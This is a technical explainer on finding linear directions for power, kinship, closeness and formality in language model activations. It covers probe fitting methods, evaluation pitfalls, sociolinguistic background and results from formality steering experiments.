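# Linear probes for power, kinship, closeness and formality in language models

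## What would it mean for a language model to represent a social relation as a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It does this by turning the text into long lists of numbers, which carry a good deal of information about what the text means. Researchers read some of that information with linear probes, simple statistical tools for finding a property along one straight line through the numbers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list successes with the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and liberal versus conservative perspective. Language also conveys who outranks whom, who is close to whom, how people are related, and how formal the occasion is. Asking whether a model represents these along the same kind of line, and whether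 it uses one line or several, requires terms from both machine learning and the study of language in society.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector for a token is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer is an activation. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses two typical models, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and activations of 2,304. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers in the Llama model. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's activation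 with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable that token is as the next one.

A property may lie along a direction, a unit vector v in the space of activations, even if none of the 4,096 numbers means anything by itself. Projecting an activation h onto v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives one score, v · h. Take the requests "Could you possibly help?" and "Help me". If some layer has a direction for politeness, the activation at the end of the polite request should score higher along it than the one at the end of the blunt request, and the same should hold for other requests that weren't used to find the direction. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that learns such a score from labelled examples. It computes w · h + b, with weights w and an offset b fitted to those examples. The probe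 is kept linear because a more flexible classifier could learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model.

Even a linear probe can succeed by detecting something other than the social relation it is meant to test. "Help me" is shorter than "Could you possibly help?", lacks a question mark, is an imperative, and contains the word "me". A probe that separates the two could be using any of these differences. The remedy is a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property being tested. Such pairs are hard to write for social properties because people express those properties through the wording that a minimal pair should hold fixed.

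### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized this idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a factor that can be changed in isolation, and define it by a set of word pairs whose members differ only in that concept, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen) for male⇒female. If γ(y) is the model's stored vector for the word y, the concept has a linear representation when γ(second word) − γ(first word) is a positive multiple of the same vector for every such pair. A parallel definition covers whole contexts. For example, changing "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England" should change the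 model's predictions about sex but not its unrelated predictions.

People had used "linear representation" in at least three senses: word pairs that differ in a concept share a difference vector, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output (steering). Park and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, these senses are connected at the model's last layer. They then tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For each concept, they averaged the difference vectors of all pairs but one and checked whether the left-out pair's difference vector aligned with that average more than those of random word pairs did. It did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. One of the 26 successful concepts was word frequency, tested with pairs of common and uncommon near-synonyms such as "bad" and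 "terrible". Formal words are often rarer, so a direction found for formality may partly reflect word frequency.

If power has a direction, then the model's representations of any two texts that differ only in who holds power should differ by roughly the same vector, whether the texts concern an army, a hospital or a family. The formal version of the hypothesis calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values can occur. Sex and language are separable, because English and French between them have "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". So are power and formality, at least in principle, because a clerk and a director can each write to the other stiffly or casually. In the scheme of Park and colleagues, separable concepts should lie at right angles, but this depends on how angles are measured. The final-layer space and the vocabulary vectors can be stretched together, in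 compensating ways, so that the angles change but the model's predictions do not. Lee and colleagues also point out that in spaces with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

A probe trained to detect one concept may also pick up another that correlates with it in the training texts. Park and colleagues imagine a collection of texts in which the French ones are disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on this collection can partly pick up maleness, whereas a direction computed from word pairs that differ only in language would not. The same problem can arise with power and formality. In ordinary text, people are probably more formal on average when they address a superior than when they address a friend, so a probe for power can also pick up formality.

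Few pairs of single words differ only in a social concept. "Boss" and "clerk" differ in occupation as well as in rank, and much of what makes a request deferential is spread over the whole sentence. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, remove the need for single-token pairs by working from differences between activations, which makes sentence pairs usable. Because their method does not rely on vocabulary vectors, the original proofs, which hold only at the last layer, support it less directly. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and according to Lee and colleagues, nobody has yet explained why.

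The idea that language models represent features as directions is still a hypothesis, and its strongest form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which need two dimensions, and models that place numbers on a spiral. Weaker versions, in which only some features have to be directions, are nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether the model uses the feature to produce its output or the feature can merely be read from the activations. A probe alone can show only that the feature can be read.

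Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent on the same kind of activations. Similarly, a probe for "senior" against "junior" might do badly on a model that represents "above the speaker" against "below the speaker", and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of rank.

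The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. The difference between two activations is a displacement, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning activations into scores. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers in the Llama model, but changing coordinates with an invertible matrix A turns a displacement v into Av and the weights w into (A⁻¹)ᵀw. So a "power direction" computed from averages and one taken from a classifier need not be the same thing, even when both work.

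### Power, solidarity and imposition

In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, Brown and Gilman (1960) studied European languages with two singular words for "you", a familiar form they called T (French tu, German du) and a polite form they called V (vous, Sie). In their definition, one person has power over another to the degree that he can control the other's behaviour. Power is nonreciprocal because two people cannot both have it over each other in the same area of behaviour. The forms of address are also nonreciprocal, since the superior says T and receives V, as medieval nobles did with commoners and parents did with children. Solidarity is the likeness or familiarity that comes from a shared family, school, profession or fate. It is symmetrical, and two people exchange T if they have it and V if they don't. Solidarity is close to what later writers call low social distance, or social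 closeness.

For centuries the two rules coexisted, and they could collide. A parent is powerful and close, so power calls for V and solidarity for T. A waiter in a strange restaurant is subordinate and distant, so the rules conflict the other way round. Brown and Gilman found that solidarity had largely won by their own day. Over six pairs of roles where the rules pull apart, only 11 per cent of French answers to their questionnaire, 12 per cent of German and 27 per cent of Italian still followed the nonreciprocal pattern. (The respondents were 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all male students visiting Boston and mostly from comfortable families, so the percentages are rough.)

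Suppose Anne says vous to Marc. She may rank below him, or they may be equals who hardly know each other. The choice may also be a matter of register, the variety of language that suits a situation, of which formality is the most studied dimension. In the drama of seventeenth-century France, nobles said vous even to their spouses, and the form became a mark of elegance. Vous is also the plural, so Anne may simply be addressing Marc and someone else together. Marc's reply would help, since tu in return suggests a difference in power and vous suggests distance, but Anne's pronoun alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Two French sentences that differ only in tu and vous may therefore have a difference vector that mixes power, distance, formality and grammatical number, even though their wording is nearly identical.

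Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, extended the analysis from pronouns to whole utterances. Requests, criticisms and the like threaten the hearer's "face", roughly the wish for approval and for freedom from interference, and speakers soften them accordingly. Three factors determine how much softening an act needs, which Matsumoto-Gray lists in a thesis on increasingly imposing questions as rank of imposition, social distance and relative power. The usual formula simply adds them:

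W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

Here W is the weight of the act, D the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P the power of the hearer over the speaker, and R the size of the imposition in that culture. "Could you possibly help?" is natural to say to a director, where P is large, to a stranger in the street, where D is large, or to an old friend being asked to carry a piano upstairs, where R is large. If a model had a perfect direction for W, all three requests would score high on it, and the score would not show which one was addressed to a superior.

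### What a probe might be reading

"The model represents power" can mean several things, which need different experiments to test. A probe may detect the meaning of a word. "Boss" implies rank and "aunt" implies kinship by definition, so a probe that scores "boss" above "clerk" has detected lexical knowledge, even if the sentence describes a boss taking orders from her clerk. A probe may instead detect a relation that the text describes between two people, as in "Amelia supervises James", where neither name implies a rank. Or it may detect the user's standing relative to the model, as when a user claims authority by writing "I run this hospital, and I need the figures by noon".

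A probe that seems to read a relation can easily be reading the meaning of individual words instead. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of family trees and other structures, then appended a question listing the people involved ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?") and read the activations at those names. Most of the structures became readable in the middle layers, but the type of family relation was already fairly readable in the early ones. They attribute this to the gender cues in the names, since a name like James rules out "mother" whatever the description says.

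*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports on 957 hierarchically related concepts in the Gemma model, but it uses "hierarchy" to mean taxonomy. It defines one concept as subordinate to another if the words that fall under the first are a subset of the words that fall under the second. "Dog" is subordinate to "mammal" in this sense because every dog is a mammal. "Clerk" is not subordinate to "manager", because clerks are not a kind of manager and both are kinds of employee. Evidence that a model represents taxonomic hierarchy geometrically is therefore not evidence about social rank.

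A direction assigns a score to one activation, whereas a social relation holds between two people. One way to represent power is to give each person a score, v · h(A) and v · h(B), and subtract one from the other. The difference changes sign when A and B trade places, which suits power because if A outranks B, then B does not outrank A. The same is true of parenthood. But a single score per person ranks everybody in one order. Brown and Gilman remarked that a pure rule of power would need a unique rank for every individual, and that even medieval Europe was not so finely structured. Power also depends on the area of life. For example, a surgeon can give a judge orders in the operating theatre but has to follow her orders in court.

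Closeness and siblinghood are usually mutual, so subtracting one person's score from the other's cannot represent them. A mutual relation must keep the same value when the two people trade places, but the difference changes sign, so it would have to be zero. Diego-Simón and colleagues had the same problem with kinship. Their probe uses the direction of the difference between two people's activations to identify the type of relation, and the length of that difference to detect whether a relation exists. They assigned no direction to "sibling of". The length stays the same when the two people trade places, so it can represent closeness. A single direction for closeness could still exist at a token that describes the pair rather than either member, such as the word "friends" or the end of a sentence about the two of them.

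## How is a social direction found and scored?

To find a direction for power, a researcher first needs a contrast she can label unambiguously, such as whether Amelia ranks above or below James. "Amelia supervises James" and "James supervises Amelia" use the same words but reverse the ranking. The superior comes first in both, so a probe could succeed by tracking whose name comes first. If she adds "James reports to Amelia" to the first class and "Amelia reports to James" to the second, the order of the names no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did something similar with true and false statements. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", then added versions containing "not" to the training data. The probes then did better on other datasets, mainly on other negated statements.

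The researcher must also decide which token's activation to read. An activation can reflect only its own token and the text before it, so the activation at "Amelia" in "Amelia supervises James" can't reveal her rank. The probe has to read later, for instance at the full stop or at a second mention of her name. To find informative positions, Marks and Tegmark copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. Copying them at the end of the statement changed whether the model classified it as true. They then read at the full stop, because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, such as all the statements ending in "China". A power probe that reads at the word "director" could likewise detect the word rather than the power relation.

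No single layer is best for every purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truth probe was 64 to 80 per cent of the way through the model at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer about 44 per cent of the way through before they began. They later tested ten depths in each of three models and found that their choice was almost as good as the best one.

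### Fitting the direction

Once she has the activations, the researcher can fit a direction to them. The simplest method needs only single words. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, describe the standard version, which takes k pairs of opposites, called seed pairs, and averages their differences:

d = (1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ − nᵢ)

Here pᵢ and nᵢ are the vectors of the two words in pair i. For formality, Erk and Apidianaki use pairs such as "winner" and "recipient", "terrible" and "disastrous", and "test" and "verify". Any other word, with vector a, then gets the score a · d/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The words in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to formality (a winner has competed for something, but a recipient may not have). Averaging over the pairs should cancel most of these differences, but it may not, since researchers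 tend to pick seed words ad hoc. One check is to leave out one seed word at a time, as Park and colleagues did with their word pairs, and see whether the omitted word scores closer to its own end of the scale.

For whole sentences, the counterpart is the difference of means:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of one class and μ⁻ that of the other. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that if the examples come in pairs, μ⁺ − μ⁻ equals the average of the differences within pairs. Anything that both halves of a pair share therefore cancels. It is also useful to check how closely the individual differences align, because Braun found across 36 datasets on the behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat that steering worked more reliably when they pointed in similar directions.

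In a simplified example with two numbers per activation, two "superior" texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two "subordinate" texts have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 0), or (1, 0) as a unit vector. Projecting an activation onto this vector gives its first coordinate, so the averages project to 4 and 1, and their midpoint, 2.5, is the threshold. A new activation, (3.2, 4), projects to 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as superior. Its second coordinate doesn't affect the score, even though it is larger than any in the training examples.

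Logistic regression looks for the weights that classify the examples best. With labels yᵢ = +1 for superior and −1 for subordinate, it minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first part grows when an example lands on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second part penalizes large weights. As Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR*, activations have thousands of coordinates and there are often only a few hundred examples or fewer, so some direction will usually separate the classes perfectly. Doubling the weights then always lowers the first part, so without a penalty they would grow without limit. In the experiment behind *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. Gao and colleagues try several values of λ and keep the one that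 does best on examples outside the training set. They also rescale every coordinate to the same spread before fitting, then divide each weight by its coordinate's original spread so that w is a direction in the model's own activation space.

On the four activations above, logistic regression also gives the direction (1, 0). With a very light penalty, it puts the boundary at 2, halfway between the closest members of the two classes, rather than at 2.5.

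### Why the best classifier may steer badly

In a second version of the example, power still runs along (1, 0), but formality runs along (1, 1), so the two overlap. The casual superior text is at (3, 0) and the formal one at (5, 2). The casual subordinate text is at (0, 0) and the formal one at (2, 2). The averages and the difference of means are the same as before, but a lightly penalized logistic regression now gives (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Along that direction, both superior texts score 3 and both subordinate texts score 0. The regression is the better detector because its scores don't depend on formality. A very formal subordinate text at (3, 3) scores 0 on the regression direction, but it scores 3 on the difference of means, above the threshold of 2.5, and is wrongly classified as superior.

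Steering reverses the advantage. Since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), adding the classifier's direction to an activation raises power by two steps and lowers formality by one. The negative weight on the second coordinate was there to cancel formality when reading, and it does something quite different when added. Adding the difference of means raises power alone. (This works only because both classes in the example are equally formal on average. If the superior texts were more formal, the difference of means would point partly along formality too.)

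The difference between the two fits in a real model depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on the Llama model and 0.80 on the Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

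Sadeghi and Becker tested the full range between the two with a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies, and how coordinates vary together, within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, as the classifier did for formality. A very large λ leaves the difference of means. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally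 well. An intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27 to 56 per cent for sentiment, but that gain disappeared in two of the three models when the steering texts matched the probe texts.

Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap earlier. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model shifted towards labelling them true. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the model labelled them true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13 with directions from the city statements, though both classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression was better at making the model label true statements false. The difference of means is therefore a reasonable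 first choice for steering, but its advantage can be small or absent.

The classifier is usually more accurate for detection. Across six models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues found that their tuned logistic probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the difference of means at the best layer. When they dropped a random fifth of the examples, the difference of means changed less than the probe did, on average over the layers.

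### Fitting graded ratings

Power and formality come in degrees, and two classes throw that information away. If people have rated each text from 1 to 5 for the authority of its writer, ridge regression can fit the ratings directly. It minimizes

Σᵢ (w · hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the rating of text i, and the penalty works as it does in logistic regression. Erk and Apidianaki fit word ratings with a similar squared error but no penalty term. If a tiger has a danger rating of 4.9 and a dolphin 2.1, the distance between their projections should reflect the difference in ratings. Erk and Apidianaki also combine the ratings with seed pairs by penalizing a fitted direction that is too far from the seed directions. When the ratings take only two values, ridge regression gives a direction in the family that Sadeghi and Becker studied, so a heavier penalty moves the direction towards the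 difference of means.

### Scoring unseen text

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of new texts that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, or when the threshold doesn't suit the new texts. Suppose the two-dimensional probe is fitted on office emails and then used on hospital notes, where every projection is higher by 2 because the notes differ in some way unrelated to power. The superior texts in the first example would score 5 and 7, and the subordinate ones 3 and 3. All four scores are above the threshold of 2.5, so the probe would label every text superior and accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, even though the direction still ranks both superior texts above both subordinate ones.

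AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks the texts and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen superior text scores higher than a randomly chosen subordinate one. It is 1 in the hospital example and 0.5 for a probe that scores texts at random.

For graded ratings, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces both the ratings and the projections with their ranks and correlates those. If people rank four writers in the order intern, nurse, consultant, director, and the probe swaps the middle two, the correlation is 0.8. Erk and Apidianaki prefer to count how many pairs are in the right order, because significance tests for correlations become unreliable on small datasets. In this example, five of the six pairs are in the right order.

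Random guessing is sometimes too weak a baseline for a probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) includes a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B will follow the user or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when they conflict. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, peaked at 0.97. But a classifier given only information such as the type of instruction reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 points, not the 47 suggested by a comparison with random guessing (0.50).

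Trying many probes and reporting the best one inflates the score. During tuning, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five layers, three fitting methods and three ways of handling the tokens, or 45 combinations, and chose logistic regression with activations averaged over the tokens. Suppose someone ran 45 uninformative probes on a test set of only 16 texts. Each would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 12 texts right. If the probes were independent, the best of them would reach at least 75 per cent accuracy about five times in six. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower, but the best score is still partly due to luck.

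To avoid an inflated score, researchers choose the layer and other settings on one set of texts and score the probe on another. Gao and colleagues use 64 per cent of the examples for training, 16 per cent for choosing the penalty and the layer, and the last 20 per cent for the final score. When examples are few, each part of the data can take a turn as the test set. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) splits the data into three parts and scores each part using the layer that did best on the other two. Choosing the best of 12 layers on the same data used for scoring would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, but the inflation can be much larger when the test set is tiny.

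Both halves of a minimal pair must go into the same set, either training or test. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below chance, when the rows were split at random, and 0.56 when the pairs were kept together. A test text whose partner is in the training set is almost a copy of a training text with the opposite label, so the probe tends to give it the wrong label. A researcher who chose a layer by scores from a random split could easily pick a bad one.

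### Comparing probes for several concepts

A researcher can test whether power and formality share an axis by fitting a probe for each and comparing the probes' weight vectors. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this for six moral concepts: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Authority here refers to the morality of respecting or subverting it, not one person's rank over another. Each concept had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 of them for training, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. He averaged the activations over each sentence and fitted a linear classifier for each concept at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. He then scaled the weight vectors to unit length and computed the cosine between the vectors for every pair of concepts.

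The six directions are mostly separate but have something in common. At layer 7, the cosines between them averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for authority and care to 0.33 for authority and loyalty. If the model had a single direction for "this is about morality", the cosines would be near 1. Unrelated directions would have cosines near 0, usually within about 0.04 in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its direction is reliable. All six probes reached 100 per cent at some layer, but the test sets had only 8 to 16 sentences, and a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it may classify well along a direction that would change with a different sample. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson randomly resampled the training pairs 200 times and refitted each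 probe. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 or more with the original. Sampling noise usually moves the cosine between two concepts' directions towards zero, so unstable directions can look more separate than they are.

The choice of neutral examples can affect the similarity between probes more than the concepts do. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. When he contrasted non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead, the average rose to 0.53, because every direction then pointed away from the same neutral point. Probes for power, closeness and formality that all used the same plain sentences as their opposite would appear to share an axis for the same reason. Each moral probe had its own matched sentences,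 so a shared neutral set can't explain their average cosine of 0.26. But moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether emotion accounts for what the moral probes share.

The direction also depends on the fitting method. With the same sentences, the average cosine between the moral concepts at the first layer was 0.22 using classifier weights and 0.41 using differences of means. For a single concept, the directions from the two methods had a cosine of only about 0.7. If one researcher used a classifier for power and another used a difference of means for formality, part of the angle between their directions would come from the difference in methods.

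## Is formality a direction in activation space?

Researchers looked for formality in word vectors before they looked for it in sentence vectors. Niu and Carpuat's *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases* used paraphrases, which keep the meaning roughly constant while the style changes, to find style dimensions in word vectors. It then used those dimensions to predict how formal a word is. *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2023) tested the simpler method of averaging the differences between seed pairs, on both words and sentences.

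### Words and sentences

Lyu and colleagues studied three features of style: formality, complexity and figurativeness (how far an expression departs from its literal meaning). They used seven seed pairs for each feature, such as "breathing" and "respiratory" for formality. To score a new text, they computed the cosine between the feature's direction and each word's vector, then took either the average or the highest value. They then compared pairs of texts with similar meanings, such as "dad" and "father", and checked whether the more formal one scored higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Formality and complexity each had one dataset of words and phrases and one of sentences, while figurativeness had only a dataset of sentences.

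They tried static embeddings, such as GloVe and fastText, and contextual models, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Static embeddings give a word the same vector everywhere, so "cool" has one vector for both weather and praise, while contextual models compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. With both kinds, the seed-pair directions beat guessing and a rule that treats the rarer word as the more formal one. On sentences, the contextual models did much better in almost every comparison. On words and phrases, the static embeddings did as well or better for some features, including formality.

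The best layers also differed between phrases and sentences. For words and phrases, the best contextual results for formality came from layers 0 and 1, where the vectors contain little or no context. For sentences, they came from the middle or final layers of RoBERTa-large. For formality and complexity, averaging the vectors over all layers up to a given one did at least as well as using a single layer in 65 to 94 per cent of the configurations, with an average gain of 2.8 to 4.3 percentage points.

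Lyu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on words. A contextual model normally receives sentences, so a single word is an unusual input. The vectors of these models also tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes cosines less informative. This property is called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 even though they are opposites in the only coordinate that varies. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Standardization subtracts the average from every coordinate and rescales each one to the same spread. It recovered some of the lost accuracy, so anisotropy explains part of the gap.

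The success on sentences is harder to interpret because the texts were not always minimal pairs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of "Those recommendations were unsolicited and undesirable" and "that's the stupidest suggestion EVER". The second is casual, but it is also angrier and has a contraction and a word in capitals. The definition of formality they adopt also refers to social relations, describing formal language as how one talks to a superior and casual language as what one uses with friends.

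### Correcting the axis with human ratings

The choice of seed words affects the direction, so Erk and Apidianaki tried to correct it with human ratings of word formality. They used the formality pairs mentioned earlier, such as "test"/"verify", as well as "highest"/"paramount" and "membership"/"affiliation". They had ratings for 1,274 words and tested each method on words whose ratings it had not used. The table shows the share of word pairs that each direction ordered correctly.

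| Model | Seed pairs only | Ratings only | Seed pairs and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Ranking the words by rarity alone scored 0.63, and random scores gave 0.51. The seed direction in BERT was only one point better than the rarity ranking. The ratings raised that margin to six points in BERT and eight in RoBERTa, but they made the GloVe direction slightly worse.

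Directions fitted to ratings alone, without seed pairs, were almost useless. Erk and Apidianaki suspect that these directions fitted the training words too closely. In a separate test with ratings of objects, such as how dangerous an animal is, they shuffled the ratings among the words and still found a direction that fitted perfectly.

The combined method also reduced the error in the predicted ratings. In GloVe, the median squared error fell from 60.5 to 1.6, and in BERT from 215.6 to 3.2. These ratings have a standard deviation of 1, though, so predicting the average rating for every word would give a squared error of about 1. The corrected directions can rank words by formality fairly well, but they are poor at estimating how formal a word is.

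### The same words in slang and literal use

These studies compare different words, which leaves open whether a direction tracks formality or just vocabulary. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, partly avoided this problem by using words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Sick" is literal in a sentence about going home ill and slang in one about how good a car looks. They collected 8,621 examples from existing text collections and social media, covering 130 such words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. GPT-4o-mini labelled the examples that did not already have a label. In the samples they checked by hand, at least 92 per cent of the examples it labelled slang were slang.

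They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a multilingual chat model with 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + c

Each fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given token. Each wᵢ is that feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature contributes to the activation, and c is a constant. The autoencoders here had 131,072 features per layer. Kialy and colleagues read the activations at the ambiguous word itself, at layers 9 and 20, and gave each feature a score:

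Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

One feature at layer 20 was active on 60 per cent of slang uses of English words and 8 per cent of literal uses, a difference of 52 percentage points. The difference was 21 points in Hebrew and 28 in Russian.

They ranked the features by Δ separately in each language, took the top 100 from each list, and kept only those on all three lists. This left 9 features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. To see how much overlap chance would produce, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the selection. The average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7, so chance is unlikely to explain an overlap of 9 or 10. But most of the top features were not shared between languages. At layer 20, 210 features were on only one list and 30 were on two.

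The ten shared features at layer 20 point in only slightly similar directions. The average cosine between their decoder vectors was 0.15, compared with an absolute cosine of about 0.02 between them and random features. If the vectors all have the same length, each has a cosine of about 0.49 with their average, compared with 0.32 for ten perpendicular vectors. "Informal register" in this model therefore looks more like a loose cluster of directions than a single direction, although one can still average them into one vector.

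### Steering with the shared features

Kialy and colleagues did that for steering. They averaged the ten decoder vectors, scaled the result to unit length and called it v. As the model wrote each token, they replaced its activation h at layer 20 with

h′ = h + αv

The experiment used six values of α from −150 to 100. Positive values should make the output more casual and negative values more formal. For each value, the model completed 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was…", in nine languages, for a total of about 1,080 completions. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

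If the steering works, formality should fall as α rises, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.51 in English and Russian and −0.40 in Hebrew. In six languages that weren't used to choose the features, it was −0.51 in Japanese, −0.50 in Thai, −0.46 in German, −0.44 in Amharic, −0.43 in Hindi and −0.33 in Georgian. Across these six, the average formality rating fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most casual, with most of the change on the casual side. About 90 per cent of the completions stayed in the right language, and nearly all the others switched to English. In Russian, the casual completions used Russian slang rather than translations of English slang.

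A correlation of −0.5 means that a linear relationship with α accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, so the effect is clear but the control is imprecise. To check whether steering in any direction would have the same effect, Kialy and colleagues also steered the model in English and German with five vectors, each built from ten random features. At α values of −150, 0 and 150, the random vectors had average correlations of 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German, compared with −0.79 and −0.74 for the shared features. These last two correlations are stronger than −0.5 partly because this test used a wider range of α, and the model's text starts to deteriorate before the upper end of that range. The results for the random vectors make it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini was simply rating damaged text as informal.

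Other sets of features also worked, which makes it harder to call this vector *the* formality direction. For each of the three source languages, Kialy and colleagues steered with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for that one. At layer 20, the correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.77, stronger than those of the ten features shared by all three. Steering also had larger effects at layer 9 than at layer 20, even though the shared features were less alike at layer 9. So quite different vectors can make Gemma's output more casual, and successful steering doesn't show that the model uses any one of them as its own measure of formality.

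In a small human check, one fluent speaker of each language rated 30 completions in English, German, Hebrew and Russian. The correlation with GPT-4o-mini's ratings was 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same Hebrew texts had a correlation of 0.62, so disagreement among humans explains some of the low agreement with GPT-4o-mini, but probably not all of it. German was the only unseen language with a human check, so the evidence for the other five, including Japanese and Amharic, depends on GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings alone.

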